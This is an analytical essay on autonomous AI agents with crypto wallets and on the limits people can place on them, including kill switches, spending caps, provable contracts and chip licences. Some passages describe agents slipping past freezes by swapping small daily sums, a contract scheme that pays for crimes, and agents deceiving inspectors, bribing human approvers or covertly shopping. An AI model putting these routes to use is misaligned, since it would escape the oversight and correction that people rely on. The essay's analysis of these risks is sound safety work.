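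It is also unclear who would benefit from the agents' independence. Xu says that machines have no drive to survive or prosper, and that somebody else has to specify their goals. If so, being a tool is no hardship for an agent, and the case for making it a peer depends on what people would gain. Someone who thought that AI systems had interests could argue differently, but Xu doesn't make that argument.

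In Xu's account, whoever creates or operates an agent would at first be liable for the harm it does, and liability would later shift to insurance and to deposits made by the agents themselves. Xu considers the first arrangement limiting because sponsors who have to pay for damage will keep tight control of their agents. For anyone worried about safety, that control is the arrangement's main advantage, and the shift could weaken it. Insurance could preserve some of the advantage, since insurers would charge more for agents with bad records, and it could compensate victims for more than a deposit would cover. A deposit is less convincing as a deterrent, because Xu also writes that nobody can fine an agent "in any meaningful way".

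The proposal includes a surprising number of restraints. Xu worries that an agent with money could hire people to do what its own safety filters forbid, and suggests contracts that let it buy computing power but not human labour. Large payments would need approval from several independent parties. Designated safety bodies could halt the payments of an agent that behaved dangerously, and critical infrastructure would have emergency kill switches. Xu describes the agents as peers, but they would not be sovereign if others could halt their payments, and they would be closer to licensed companies than to free citizens.

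### What the builders want

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had deployed decentralised agents about why they did it. The interviewees were five developers, three founders or co-founders, two researchers, a manager and two others who had built products, and each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Hu and colleagues also analysed ten public recordings, eight of them from a 2025 Ethereum summit on agents.

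Interviewing is a reasonable way to find out which motives exist, but it can't establish how common they are. The researchers recruited partly through referrals from earlier interviewees, which tends to produce a sample of people with similar backgrounds, as they acknowledge. Nearly all the interviewees worked in the industry, and the researchers did not set out to include people who had lost money to an agent. The interviews also can't show whether the agents delivered what their builders hoped for.

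**Freedom from manipulation by an owner.** The main motive was distrust of people. One developer said that "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do". Another explained that when an agent holds the keys to a stock of tokens, investors believe that nobody will "dump" them (sell them all at once and crash the price). The worry about dumping is realistic, but a contract that locks the tokens for a year would deal with it without anyone giving up control of an agent. The claim about trickery is wrong as a general rule because language models can deceive people, as Hu and colleagues point out.

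**Resistance to censorship.** No single company or official can easily edit or remove an agent that runs on a decentralised network. This could protect an agent that publishes news a government dislikes, but it protects one that publishes fraudulent investment advice equally well. The protection was incomplete in practice. A manager at a finance company noted that the models were not on the ledger and that agents mostly interacted on centralised platforms. A game developer said that most agents "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access" (access to other companies' services).

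Some builders want communities to own agents together and use them to distribute grants or carry out agreed policies. Everyone can see the payments, and, as one builder put it, nobody has to wake up at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction. But a community that owns an agent presumably wants to be able to correct it. One developer described a system in which a group of keyholders or a members' vote governs updates to the agent. People can still overrule the agent under this system, but that power belongs to a group instead of one person.

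Several interviewees had already started putting controls back. One had added a kill switch to Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents issue tokens and produce offspring. The switch stops an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks. This removes unpopular agents, but a harmful agent with enthusiastic investors would keep running. Andy Ayrey, who created the chatbot Truth Terminal, considered a charitable trust to hold its assets, with trustees to guide its development. Hu and colleagues observe that such arrangements depend on the creator's cooperation, and a reckless creator could leave them out.

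### Buterin's reply to Wen

Vitalik Buterin answered Wen on X on 19 February 2026. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* quotes his opening line, "Bro, this is wrong." His central objection was that "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs" is bad for the world.

He didn't define the term precisely, but feedback distance probably means how far an AI can go before a person sees the results and can change what it does next. The distance is short if the travel agent's owner reads each plan before the agent books it, and longer if the owner only looks at the bill after a month of bookings. Publishing an agent's actions shortens only part of the distance, because people may still be unable to correct what they see. For example, nobody can order Costanza to make different decisions, even though its decisions are public on the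 ledger.

Buterin's worry takes different forms for today's AI and for much stronger AI. With today's systems, he argued, long feedback distance produces "slop", low-quality material that solves nobody's problems and isn't even much fun. He had made a similar argument in August 2025, when, according to CryptoRank's *Vitalik Buterin Slams Agentic AI Models, Prefers Open-Weight AI Models Instead*, he was frustrated that developers were trying to make AI as "agentic" as possible because he thought more paths for human input would give better results.

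An automaton gets feedback in the sense that it runs out of money unless somebody pays it, but a payment shows only that the payer wanted something. The payer may be another program or the victim of a fraud, and anyone else the agent harms has no say. The agent whose developer gave it 21.50 USDC fits Buterin's view fairly well, since all its income came from tasks that people had set.

Once AI becomes powerful enough to be truly dangerous, Buterin continued, lengthening the distance maximises the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome". "Maximises" is an exaggeration, since deliberately building an agent to do harm would be riskier, but the reasoning is sound. People can usually recover from an AI's mistake if they notice it and can still act. An agent with its own money and copies on many machines could take away their ability to act.

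As models improve, they will need less human help to produce good work, so the complaint about slop should weaken. Buterin claimed only that human input would improve results for "quite a while". Meanwhile, the danger from an uncorrectable mistake grows, because a more capable agent can do more before anyone reacts. Good work from an unsupervised agent is therefore poor evidence that supervision has become unnecessary.

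Buterin also objected to calling Automaton sovereign when it ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused Wen of encouraging people to ignore "centralized trust assumptions", a habit that Ethereum exists to fight. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* adds that giving an agent a wallet doesn't make it decentralised if its intelligence still comes from a central provider.

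Buterin is right about the label, but correcting the inaccuracy would worsen the problem in his other objection. Dependence on two companies makes an automaton easier to stop. If Wen answered the criticism by switching to an open model on independent hardware, the agents would deserve the name "sovereign", but the feedback distance would be even longer. Buterin can consistently hold that the description is false and that making it true would be worse, but readers who take his criticism of the label as advice to decentralise further will have overlooked his concern about feedback distance.

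Both objections rest on Buterin's view that the point of Ethereum is "to set us free", not to create something else that acts freely while people's own circumstances stay the same or get worse. As in his post on AGI ten days earlier, he wanted developers to choose AI's direction instead of speeding it up. In January 2025 he had contrasted independent, self-replicating digital life with "mecha suits for the human mind", a reference to the giant robots of Japanese fiction, which make their pilots stronger but stay under their control. Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, discuss a related idea, "sanctuary technology", which should provide safety and coordination without taking away individual freedom.

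Buterin can influence what developers choose to build, but Ethereum can't enforce this preference. On the same day as his reply to Wen, he promoted FOCIL, a proposed change that would let randomly chosen participants require waiting transactions to be included in the ledger. He said it would work even if a hostile buyer controlled every slot for adding to the ledger. FOCIL would help an automaton as much as a dissident whose payments a government wanted to block, because the network doesn't distinguish between their signatures.

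### Marino and Juels's three routes to harm

Marino and Juels argue that a harmful agent is more dangerous with access to a blockchain than with a bank account. They start from four properties of blockchains. *Sovereignty* means no bank or government can halt a payment. *Immutability* means nobody can erase or reverse a completed payment. *Pseudonymity* means accounts belong to keys rather than named people. *Trustless transactions* let strangers make deals that a contract carries out automatically.

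They identify three ways these properties could lead to harm when an AI agent uses them: autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. They illustrate each with their example of the agent that launches a pyramid scheme.

**Autonomy** comes from sovereignty and immutability. The scheme's contract can keep collecting money from new victims after the agent has stopped. The agent could also do nothing visibly wrong for a long time. It might earn money from ordinary trading and later spend it on computers for a cyberattack, and there would be no bank account to close.

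**Anonymity** comes from the use of pseudonyms. Investigators who find the pyramid scheme may not be able to tell which agent launched it, so they can't stop that agent from launching another. They may not know that an agent was responsible at all, which makes it hard to estimate how common the problem is.

**Automaticity** comes from trustless transactions. The agent could bet some of its proceeds on the death of a politician and then publish a contract offering a reward for killing them. The killer would have to trust only the contract, not another criminal, who might be unreliable. The contract could pay out even after the operator had shut the agent down, and the killer might never learn that an AI had made the offer. Honest suppliers could also help unknowingly, for instance by renting computers to an anonymous customer.

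Marino and Juels go too far in arguing that these routes don't arise when an agent uses ordinary money. People run pyramid schemes through banks, and an agent with a stolen identity or a human accomplice could do the same. But a bank can freeze the account once it finds out, so a ledger mainly makes such harm harder to interrupt. Their position paper also doesn't demonstrate any of these attacks with a working agent.

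Their proposed guardrails include spending limits, transactions that need approval from several keyholders, reversible payments, kill switches, and software that looks for signs of agents in transaction records. They would also have stablecoin issuers demand evidence, such as a fingerprint or face scan on a phone, that a human has approved an unusual payment, though they warn that an agent might persuade people to approve without thinking.

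Most of these measures suit an agent whose developer gives it a wallet. But an agent could write its own tools from publicly available code and open an account without its developer's knowledge. Marino and Juels therefore want developers to test every agent for this ability, including agents that aren't meant to handle money. The evaluation group METR already checks whether models can set up a Bitcoin wallet, because acquiring resources is a step towards self-replication.

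### Contracts that pay for crimes

Allen and colleagues describe how a smart contract could offer a reward like the one for the politician's death without anyone having to trust anyone else. They list these "rogue smart contracts" as a future risk. The contract would use an oracle to have a language model check whether news reports showed that the crime had happened. Their example is a reward for vandalising the Washington Monument.

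1. The vandal chooses a distinctive detail in advance, such as a red balloon, and sends the contract a sealed version of it that nobody can read or change.
2. The vandal flies a giant red balloon from the monument, and newspapers report it.
3. The vandal reveals the detail, and the contract confirms that it matches the sealed version.
4. The contract asks the language model whether news reports of the vandalism mention a red balloon.
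5. The model says yes, and the contract pays.

The sealed detail shows that the claimant knew about the balloon beforehand. The detail would need to be unusual, or somebody could seal a thousand guesses and claim the reward for another person's crime. The contract may not need a sealed detail when the evidence is a document from a source the oracle can authenticate. A similar contract could pay for a company's stolen plans or a whistleblower's name, using the model to assess the material's value.

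One person could post the reward and another could collect it, without any autonomous agent being involved. But the scheme would let an agent with money and no body cause physical harm through people who had never heard of the agent.

The oracle is a promising place to intervene because its model could refuse to answer questions that would help a crime. A question about balloons in the news is innocent by itself, so Allen and colleagues suggest also giving the model the contract's code, which shows how the answer would be used. This would still produce some false alarms and miss some crimes. Criminals could also set up their own oracle with a model that never refuses, but they would have to persuade other criminals to trust it, which brings back part of the problem the contract was supposed to solve.

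### Whether exchanges, issuers and public records restore control

Marino and Juels write that accounts on a blockchain "can never be frozen", but later acknowledge that the issuers of USDC and Tether can freeze their tokens. They also recognise other limits to their argument. Exchanges that trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money often have to identify their customers, and the public record can help investigators identify who is behind an account. A ledger's community can also roll back its history, as Ethereum's has done at least once, but this requires agreement across the network and is not a remedy for everyday fraud.

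How much these controls help depends on what the agent does with its money. Suppose the pyramid scheme has collected $1 million in USDC. Circle could freeze the contract's balance. The contract would still exist, but the agent couldn't use the money. If the scheme had collected ether instead, no issuer could freeze it. Investigators could follow the ether from account to account and ask an exchange to block it on arrival, but the agent might use an exchange in a country with lax rules, or a mixer, a service that pools many people's money to hide where it came from.

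An agent whose only goal is to keep running is harder to catch. If it spends $8 a day on servers, it can hold its savings in ether and swap $8 into USDC each morning. Circle could freeze no more than a day's spending at a time. If the server company accepts stablecoins, the agent never needs an exchange. Marino and Juels expect this to become easier as stablecoins replace ordinary money in more transactions, and they note that money launderers increasingly use stablecoins even though issuers can freeze them.

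All these controls also require someone to notice the problem and identify the right account. They work best against large thefts whose victims complain, and worst against a small agent that pays its bills without attracting attention. The company that rents such an agent a server or a model is probably better placed to control it than any financial institution. Builders who value censorship resistance will see all these controls as defects, because they can be used to freeze a dissident's money as well as a fraudster's.

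### Protecting an unreliable model from tampering

Sealing an agent inside an enclave or a contract prevents people from changing it but doesn't improve its judgement. Hu and colleagues describe a paradox in which builders remove the need to trust a person but then have to trust a language model that invents facts and can be hard to predict. Sealing an agent also doesn't control what it reads, so adversaries can mislead it even if the enclave works perfectly. In the Spore.fun experiment, adversaries filled an agent's Twitter feed with posts about a token until the agent treated the token as its own.

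Whether the seal is worthwhile depends on which is the greater danger, the person or the model. Let q be the yearly chance that the keyholder abuses the power to intervene, e the chance that the model makes a disastrous mistake, and f the share of such mistakes that the keyholder would stop in time. If either kind of disaster costs the same, destroying the key reduces the expected loss only when

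q > e × f

Suppose a fund holds $100,000. Each year, the keyholder has a 2% chance of stealing it, and the model has a 10% chance of losing it through a mistake, though the keyholder would stop half of those mistakes. Destroying the key saves $2,000 a year in expected theft but adds $5,000 a year in expected losses from mistakes, so the investors should keep the key. If better models cut the chance of a mistake to 2%, the added loss falls to $1,000 a year, and the investors would do better to destroy the key.

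These invented numbers show why a sealed agent can make sense for investors when their manager is dishonest and the program is dependable. But the calculation covers only the investors. An agent that never loses their money might profit by defrauding other people, who would want someone to have a key.

The keyholder's power could be limited to stopping the agent and returning each investor's money. The keyholder could still stop the agent without good reason, but couldn't steal the fund. Hu and colleagues write that a kill switch defeats the purpose of trustlessness because it keeps a human in control. That follows if the purpose is to remove all human control, but a switch this limited is compatible with trustlessness meant only to prevent theft.

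Another option is to seal only the code that sets the limits and let people replace the model. The travel agent's owner benefits from a $5 cap that the agent can't alter, but would gain nothing from being unable to switch to a better model.

### Whether limits survive competition

Bounded autonomy, in which an agent acts freely within limits that a person can tighten, gives people most of what Wen and Xu want. But it might not last, because an owner whose agent waits for approval will lose business to one whose agent doesn't. The first owner raises the spending cap, then allows more recipients, then lets the agent earn money and pay for its own server, and eventually stops reading the reports. Each step is reasonable, but the agent ends up running without supervision even though nobody decided that it should.

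This prediction is based on incentives, and it is more plausible for some limits than for others. Competition rewards speed and a wide choice of actions, so it will probably loosen spending caps and lists of approved recipients. It gives owners much less reason to destroy the key that lets them stop the agent, because a rarely used key doesn't slow the agent down and is valuable when something goes wrong. Owners could therefore keep the ability to stop an agent after most limits on its actions are gone, though this will be of little use if nobody is monitoring the agent.

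A founder could sometimes gain customers by giving up control. Builders told Hu and colleagues that investors in a fund run by an AI may prefer one whose founder can't touch the money. Competition for attention can also encourage founders to give up control, because an agent that nobody can stop makes a better story than one with a careful owner. The interviewees described agents competing for followers and investment, with the money going to whichever had the most exciting story.

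The law could add to this pressure or remove it. One developer told Hu and colleagues that the team was legally responsible because it controlled whether its agent kept running, even though someone else had launched a token connected with the agent. If courts generally reasoned this way, operators could try to escape responsibility by giving up control, which would leave no one legally responsible for the most dangerous agents. A rule that held people responsible for launching an agent, whether or not they could still stop it, would give them a reason to keep control. The rule would be hard to enforce against people who launched agents anonymously, but a company that wants customers, investors and a bank account usually has to give its name.

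## How ledger-based limits compare with other bottom-up proposals

Limiting what an agent can do doesn't require a ledger. A bank can cap a card, a phone can deny a program access to photos, and a shop can refuse orders from software. Many of these measures are also bottom-up, meaning that users and developers can adopt them without waiting for a regulator or an AI company. Five questions help compare them with smart contracts: what a measure restrains, who enforces it, what its users must trust, whether an agent or its operator can avoid it, and whether anyone can undo a mistake.

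### Limits from banks, shops and cloud companies

The travel agent's owner could get much of the protection of a capped wallet from a virtual card, a card number that a bank issues for one purpose and can cancel without affecting the main account. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*, reports that in October 2026 the payments processor FIS backed giving individual agents such cards, each with a spending limit, a list of approved merchants and an expiry date. The owner's wallet contract has the same three rules, but with a card the bank enforces them.

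Walmart announced its own version the same month. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* explains that customers will register each assistant as a separate profile in their account. They can approve every purchase or let the agent spend up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200. CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* says that agents cannot see card details and that customers can revoke an agent's access at any time. According to iProUP's *Walmart lanza agentes de IA que podrán hacer las compras*, the usual returns policy applies if an agent orders the wrong thing.

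Developers can also set a time limit on AWS's session caps. The example in AWS's *Create a payment session* lets an agent spend $100 within an hour. AWS checks each payment against the budget before signing it, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026). The Paypers' *AWS adds agent checkout via AgentCore payments* describes a stricter rule that AWS has added for agents that work on merchants' own websites. The buyer must approve the exact items and the total, and AWS keeps a signed approval record that the agent cannot change.

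Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses a different problem, which is that a merchant that receives an order from an agent can't tell whether the agent's owner wanted it. AP2 addresses this with signed statements called mandates. IBM's *AI gets a wallet* gives the example of someone who wants concert tickets the moment they go on sale.

1. The buyer signs a mandate that describes the tickets and sets conditions, such as a maximum price.
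2. The agent finds tickets that meet the conditions, and a second mandate records the exact purchase.
3. A linked mandate authorises the payment for that purchase.
4. If the parties later disagree, they can use the mandates as evidence.

The current draft, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, adds receipts for the purchase and the payment. A mandate proves what the buyer authorised, but it stops a bad payment only if a merchant or payment company checks it and refuses the payment. Google has given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on passkeys, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop it, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). The companies that already run card payments will therefore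 help decide how agents use them.

### What a ledger adds to a payment limit

Gong values ledger payments mainly because they let an agent buy small digital services without opening an account with each seller, negotiating a contract or sending every purchase to a person at a checkout. Decentralisation as an ideal has little to do with it. Allen and colleagues also see promise in low fees and in a payment system that does not require a human account holder, but they conclude that the crypto industry has not yet shown a quantitative advantage over centralised payments.

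Combined billing and prepaid credit reduce the ledger's fee advantage over cards. A card's minimum fee of about 30 cents is too high for a one-cent forecast, but a weather service could bill once for 500 forecasts, and the fee would then be 6% of the $5 total. A company could also sell prepaid credit that many services accept. The ledger is more useful when an agent buys once from each of 500 sellers that have no payment company in common.

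The ledger is also open to sellers that a card company would reject. Cross reports that when a customer disputes a purchase made by an agent, card network rules written for human buyers make the merchant liable by default. Someone therefore has to know who the merchant is and whether it can pay. A ledger can accept anonymous sellers because its payments never have to be reversed. But that also leaves the travel agent's owner without a refund when a purchase goes wrong, so a fair comparison of costs would have to include those losses.

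The two approaches already overlap. AWS enforces its budgets on its own servers, while the payments can settle on a ledger through x402. The Paypers' *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* reports that AWS also supports the Machine Payment Protocol, co-authored by the payments company Stripe. For a developer who trusts AWS, the ledger is one way to move the money and has no part in setting the limit.

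### Models and checks on the user's own device

An owner can also run the model at home. The prompts stay on the owner's machine, and no company can swap in a cheaper model or withdraw the service. The model can still make mistakes, so the owner needs a checking program between the model and whatever it can affect. If the model proposes to delete 2,000 photographs, the program checks the deletion against the owner's rules and allows it, refuses it or asks the owner.

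Such checks can protect things that a wallet contract ignores, including files, messages and passwords. The owner can also easily undo some mistakes, for example by restoring deleted photographs from a backup, but cannot recall a photograph that the agent has sent to a stranger. However, the owner of the machine can remove the checks. Other people may never find out, because no intermediary can monitor an agent that runs locally, as Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. This privacy attracts honest users, but it also protects people whose agents commit fraud.

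Local models fit into Buterin's broader strategy of defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which he set out in November 2023. The strategy favours technologies that make people harder to attack without giving anyone control over them. His examples include cleaner indoor air to slow epidemics, more secure software, and tools that help readers judge claims online. If protection is cheap and widespread, people depend less on a government or a large company for safety.

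D/acc guides the choice of what to build but does not itself restrain any agent. It can also be hard to tell which technologies are defensive. A capped wallet clearly is, because it reduces the owner's losses and gives nobody power over other people. A ledger that cannot block a payment is harder to classify, as is a model that finds flaws in smart contracts, because both developers and thieves can use it. Developing defences faster helps only if people have them before the attacks arrive.

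### IDs, incident reports and reversals without a ledger

Chan and colleagues compare agent safety to road safety. Training an AI model to behave well is like teaching someone to drive, but roads also need traffic lights, speed cameras and emergency lanes. They call the equivalent for agents "agent infrastructure", meaning shared systems outside the agent that affect how it deals with others. This infrastructure can include ledgers but does not depend on them.

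One part is an agent ID, which would distinguish one running copy of an agent from another and could link each copy to a person or company responsible for it. A trusted intermediary could keep that person's or company's name private and reveal it only when necessary, much as an internet provider can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. Certificates could add claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or whether a person reviews its actions.

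Certificates are only as reliable as the organisations that issue them. Chan and colleagues cite the privacy certifier TRUSTe, which often approved websites without doing the checks it claimed. Research from 2009 found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without it, perhaps because the least trustworthy sites had the most to gain from being certified.

Another part of the proposal deals with harm after it happens. People and agents could report incidents, which would give investigators some information even about agents that run on private machines. Services could also build in ways to reverse an agent's actions. For example, two owners might let their agents trade on condition that the deal is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. But merchants cannot plan if many orders may be reversed, and owners who expect a refund may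 supervise their agents less carefully. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance with a deductible, so that owners still bear part of each loss.

These measures also differ in how widely they must be adopted to be useful. A company can review and reverse its own agents' actions without waiting for anyone else, but an ID is of little use until other companies recognise it. Once they do, a bad standard may be hard to replace. For example, the system that directs traffic between internet networks does not verify the routes each network announces. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took the site down worldwide, yet networks have been slow to adopt a more secure version of the system. An agent registry that let anyone create thousands of identities could become just as entrenched.

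### Provable contracts

A spending policy lists what an agent may do, whereas a provable contract states a condition that every action must meet. The agent has to supply a mathematical proof that its proposed action meets that condition. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) introduced provable contracts as a generalisation of smart contracts.

Suppose the travel agent writes a program to search its owner's email for booking confirmations. The owner wants a guarantee that the program never sends the contents of an email to anyone else.

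1. The owner, or a standards body, writes this condition in a formal language such as Lean, which a computer can check.
2. The agent writes the program and a proof that it meets the condition on every possible input.
3. A small checking program verifies each step of the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the program runs. Otherwise it never gets access to the email.

With provable contracts, the owner does not have to trust the agent or understand its code. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is easy. Omohundro's *Regulating AGI* mentions a 708-line checker for one formal language. The checker can run on secure hardware or on a ledger, so a ledger is useful but not essential. Provable contracts also avoid much of the inconvenience of narrow limits, because the agent may do anything it can prove acceptable, including things the owner never thought to list.

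AI systems were only beginning to write such proofs when Omohundro described the scheme, but they have improved quickly, as the recent proofs for 123 software libraries show. Stating the right condition is still difficult. Omohundro accepts that formalising the relevant parts of fields such as physics and economics will take enormous effort. He expects AI to translate textbooks into formal language, which typically makes the text four to ten times longer. A person would then have to confirm that the translation keeps the textbook's meaning.

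Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define which actions may occur. This is convincing for software and many machines, but much less so for social behaviour. A rule against sending email contents is easy to formalise, but a rule against misleading a customer is harder because it depends on what the customer believes. Their claim that proof is the only path to guaranteed safety may be true of strict guarantees, but a guarantee covers only the harms that someone has defined.

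Omohundro also rejects the common proposal that a person approve an agent's actions, because people are too slow and a capable agent could deceive, bribe or blackmail them. He would have people write the rules and computers apply them. That is sensible for millions of routine actions, but when a rule turns out to be wrong, someone still needs the power to stop the agent and change the rule.

### Guarantees built into AI chips

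AI chips could enforce some rules themselves. A chip might block its own connection to a cluster above a certain size, log large jobs in a record its owner cannot alter, or stop working unless it regularly receives a signed licence.

In January 2025 Buterin described an emergency version, which he would use only if legal liability proved too weak. Every industrial-scale AI machine would need three signatures a week from major international bodies to keep running. The same signatures would cover every machine, so the signers could not quietly exempt one company. The chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a ledger. The signers could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two by withholding their signatures.

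This would slow the most powerful AI systems but would control a travel agent poorly, because its model needs little computing power. A chip can measure the size of a job but cannot detect whether the result is a timetable or a fraudulent advertisement. Chips already in use would lack the new controls, and Omohundro notes that small models can run on phones and other consumer hardware. As with enclaves, the guarantees would be weakest where an owner can tamper with the hardware. The controls would also require cooperation from chip makers and governments, which makes them the least bottom-up of these proposals.

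### Separate markets for agents

Automated trading can fail faster than people can respond. It was probably a main cause of the 2010 "flash crash", when share prices collapsed suddenly. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, warns that agents negotiating and paying at high speed could cause similar failures across the wider economy. It suggests keeping agents' markets partly separate from human ones.

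Agents in such a market might use their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for dollars. If the travel agent's owner exchanged $50 for agent credits that became worthless, the owner would lose the $50, and the exchange controls would slow the spread of the failure. Automated monitors would watch for fraud, a second automated system could freeze suspicious payments, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. Ledgers that nobody can alter would give investigators a permanent record, but not every payment would be final because the system could still freeze accounts.

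A sealed market would be useless, because an AI travel agent, for example, has to book real hotels. Each connection to the outside economy lets problems through as well as goods and services. No single company or owner controls how separate the markets are, because that depends on what everyone does. A merchant that accepts dollars directly from agents gains customers, while the risk to the wider economy falls on everybody. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect agents to end up trading in the ordinary economy unless people coordinate to prevent it. They propose starting with supervised trials, such as letting agents manage a university campus's electricity.

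### The comparison

| Measure | What it restrains | Who enforces it | What users must trust | How to avoid it | Can anyone undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped wallet on a ledger | Payments from one wallet | A smart contract | The code, the ledger and the safety of the owner's key | Use another wallet | Only if the recipient agrees |
| Escrow or deposits on a ledger | Payment for bad work, or profit from misconduct | A contract, often relying on an evaluator | The evaluator and the code | Deal only with clients who don't require it | Yes, until the contract releases the money |
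| Virtual cards, mandates and agent profiles | Purchases from one account | Banks, shops and payment companies | Those companies | Pay in another way | Often, through a dispute or return |
| Checks on the user's device | Access to files, accounts and tools | Software on the device | That software and the owner's settings | Switch the checks off | Deletions, if there is a backup; leaks, no |
| IDs, incident reports and reversals | Anonymous misconduct and its effects | Services that require them | Issuers of IDs and certificates | Stay unregistered or pose as a person | Where the service controls the record |
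| Provable contracts | Any action that has to pass the checker | A proof checker | The stated rule, the checker and its hardware | Find a route that bypasses the checker | Not in itself; it blocks bad actions beforehand |
| AI chip guarantees | Large-scale computing | The chip | Its maker and whoever signs licences | Use older chips or smaller models | No; it only prevents further computing |
| Separate agent markets | Harm spreading to the wider economy | Market operators and currency exchanges | The operators | Trade outside the market | Often, if an operator can freeze payments |

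Measures run by companies that control the record do best in the last column. Users who move to a ledger give up the remedy these companies can provide in return for protection from them. This is usually a bad trade for ordinary shopping, because an agent is more likely to order the wrong shoes than a bank is to seize $50. It makes more sense for people who have reason to fear their bank, or for two agents that no payment company will serve.

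Allen and colleagues stress that a bad reputation comes too late to protect the first victim. They recommend spending caps, limits on how often an agent can pay, and "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent whose spending suddenly accelerates. These measures work on a ledger, but a circuit breaker only stops further payments.

### A bad result from an unknown agent

Suppose the travel agent's owner uses a wheelchair and needs hotels in Lisbon with step-free entrances. The travel agent finds an unknown agent that sells lists of such hotels for $4. The travel agent pays through x402 and receives a list on which half the hotels have stairs at the entrance.

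The capped wallet works as intended when it allows the $4 payment, which is below the $5 daily limit, but it can't recover the money. The travel agent could leave a bad review on a public registry, but most reviews there come from accounts that appear to be connected. Escrow would have held the payment, but an evaluator might have to phone every hotel, which would cost more than $4.

With a virtual card, the owner could dispute the charge, but an anonymous agent would probably be unable to accept the card. That would have prevented this loss, though it would also have prevented a purchase from an honest, competent unknown agent. If a known seller had taken the order under AP2, a mandate specifying step-free entrances would help show that the list was not what the buyer ordered.

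An ID linked to a legal person would give the owner someone to complain to. The operator of a separate agent market could freeze the payment while a second model checked the list against the hotels' websites. The operator could also expel the seller if it often sold bad lists. The seller might return under a new name, so Tomašev and colleagues discuss credentials showing that each account belongs to a unique human. Some systems establish this by scanning people's irises, which many people would reasonably refuse for a $4 transaction.

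A provable contract could restrict payment to hotels that a named database lists as step-free. This would catch invented entries but not errors in the database. Rules built into AI chips would not help here, because both agents could be running permitted models.

The $4 is the smaller part of the risk. An owner who relies on the list and books a non-refundable room could lose $300 and may have nowhere to sleep. The most useful check therefore happens before the booking, such as having a model on the owner's device compare the list with each hotel's own description. The spending cap also helps, because a $300 room exceeds it and needs the owner's approval, which gives the owner a chance to phone the hotel.

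### Agents that stay outside

The operators of dangerous agents have the least reason to adopt any of these measures. Someone planning a fraud will not register the agent, give it a cap or run it on a chip that reports large jobs, so voluntary measures mainly protect careful people from accidents.

Omohundro replies that a model does harm through its actions, and most actions depend on a service someone else provides. Social networks, email providers, cloud companies and drone makers could refuse to serve any AI without a reliable record of who made and modified it. An operator could still run an unregistered model at home, but the model could do much less.

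Some companies already block outside agents. Cross reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab stop unauthorised outside agents from moving customers' money, and that Schwab blocks a double-digit number of attempts each week. That figure does not show how many attempts succeed. The Straits Times reports that Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, from its site in September 2026. Amazon also sells its own AI shopping tools, so a company's power to exclude unsafe agents can also be used to exclude competitors.

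How well refusal works depends on what the agent needs. To steal from a particular Schwab account, an agent has to get past Schwab, so Schwab's refusal is enough. An agent that only needs a server can try many suppliers. If there are 100 and each has a 95% chance of refusing it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one accepts is 99.4%. Refusal protects particular targets well, but it won't stop an agent from finding a host unless nearly every host takes part.

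An agent can also pretend to be a person. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's browser agent had covertly made purchases on Amazon's site. Chan and colleagues note that the puzzles websites use to tell people from software are unreliable. Services could require all users to prove they are human, but this would burden people who don't use agents, and a person could pass the check and then hand the account to an agent.

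Governments could close some of these gaps. Tomašev and colleagues mention that the law might even ban transactions with unregistered agents. Suppliers would then have a reason to refuse these agents even when a competitor might accept them. Such a law would make bottom-up tools more effective, but it would mean waiting for action by the authorities that those tools were supposed to make unnecessary.

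### Which measures work together

The travel agent's owner could easily combine several measures. Device permissions would protect the photographs, a capped wallet or virtual card would limit spending, and the agent could use escrow for jobs expensive enough to justify an evaluator. Formal proofs could check the wallet's code. If one measure failed, the others would still limit some of the damage, provided they did not all depend on the same key or company.

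IDs conflict with anonymity, but cryptography can reduce this conflict. An agent could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it belongs to a registered owner without revealing which one. An intermediary could keep the owner's name for serious disputes, though the owner would have to trust the intermediary not to reveal the name without good reason.

Secrecy about an agent's code causes a similar problem, because outsiders who can't read the program can't easily check a certificate. Allen and colleagues describe a workaround in which a language model inspects the code inside a secure enclave and publishes a score with the code's fingerprint. The agent then runs in an enclave that attests to the same fingerprint, so clients know the score applies to the program they are dealing with. The method still depends on the enclaves being secure, and a developer might write code that deceives the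 inspecting model.

Other combinations require a choice. An agent cannot be unstoppable if it runs on chips that need a weekly licence. A payment cannot be final and reversible at the same time, but it can become final after a delay. For example, escrow could hold the $4 for the hotel list for a day so that the travel agent has time to check the list against the hotels' websites, while one-cent payments for forecasts could still settle immediately.
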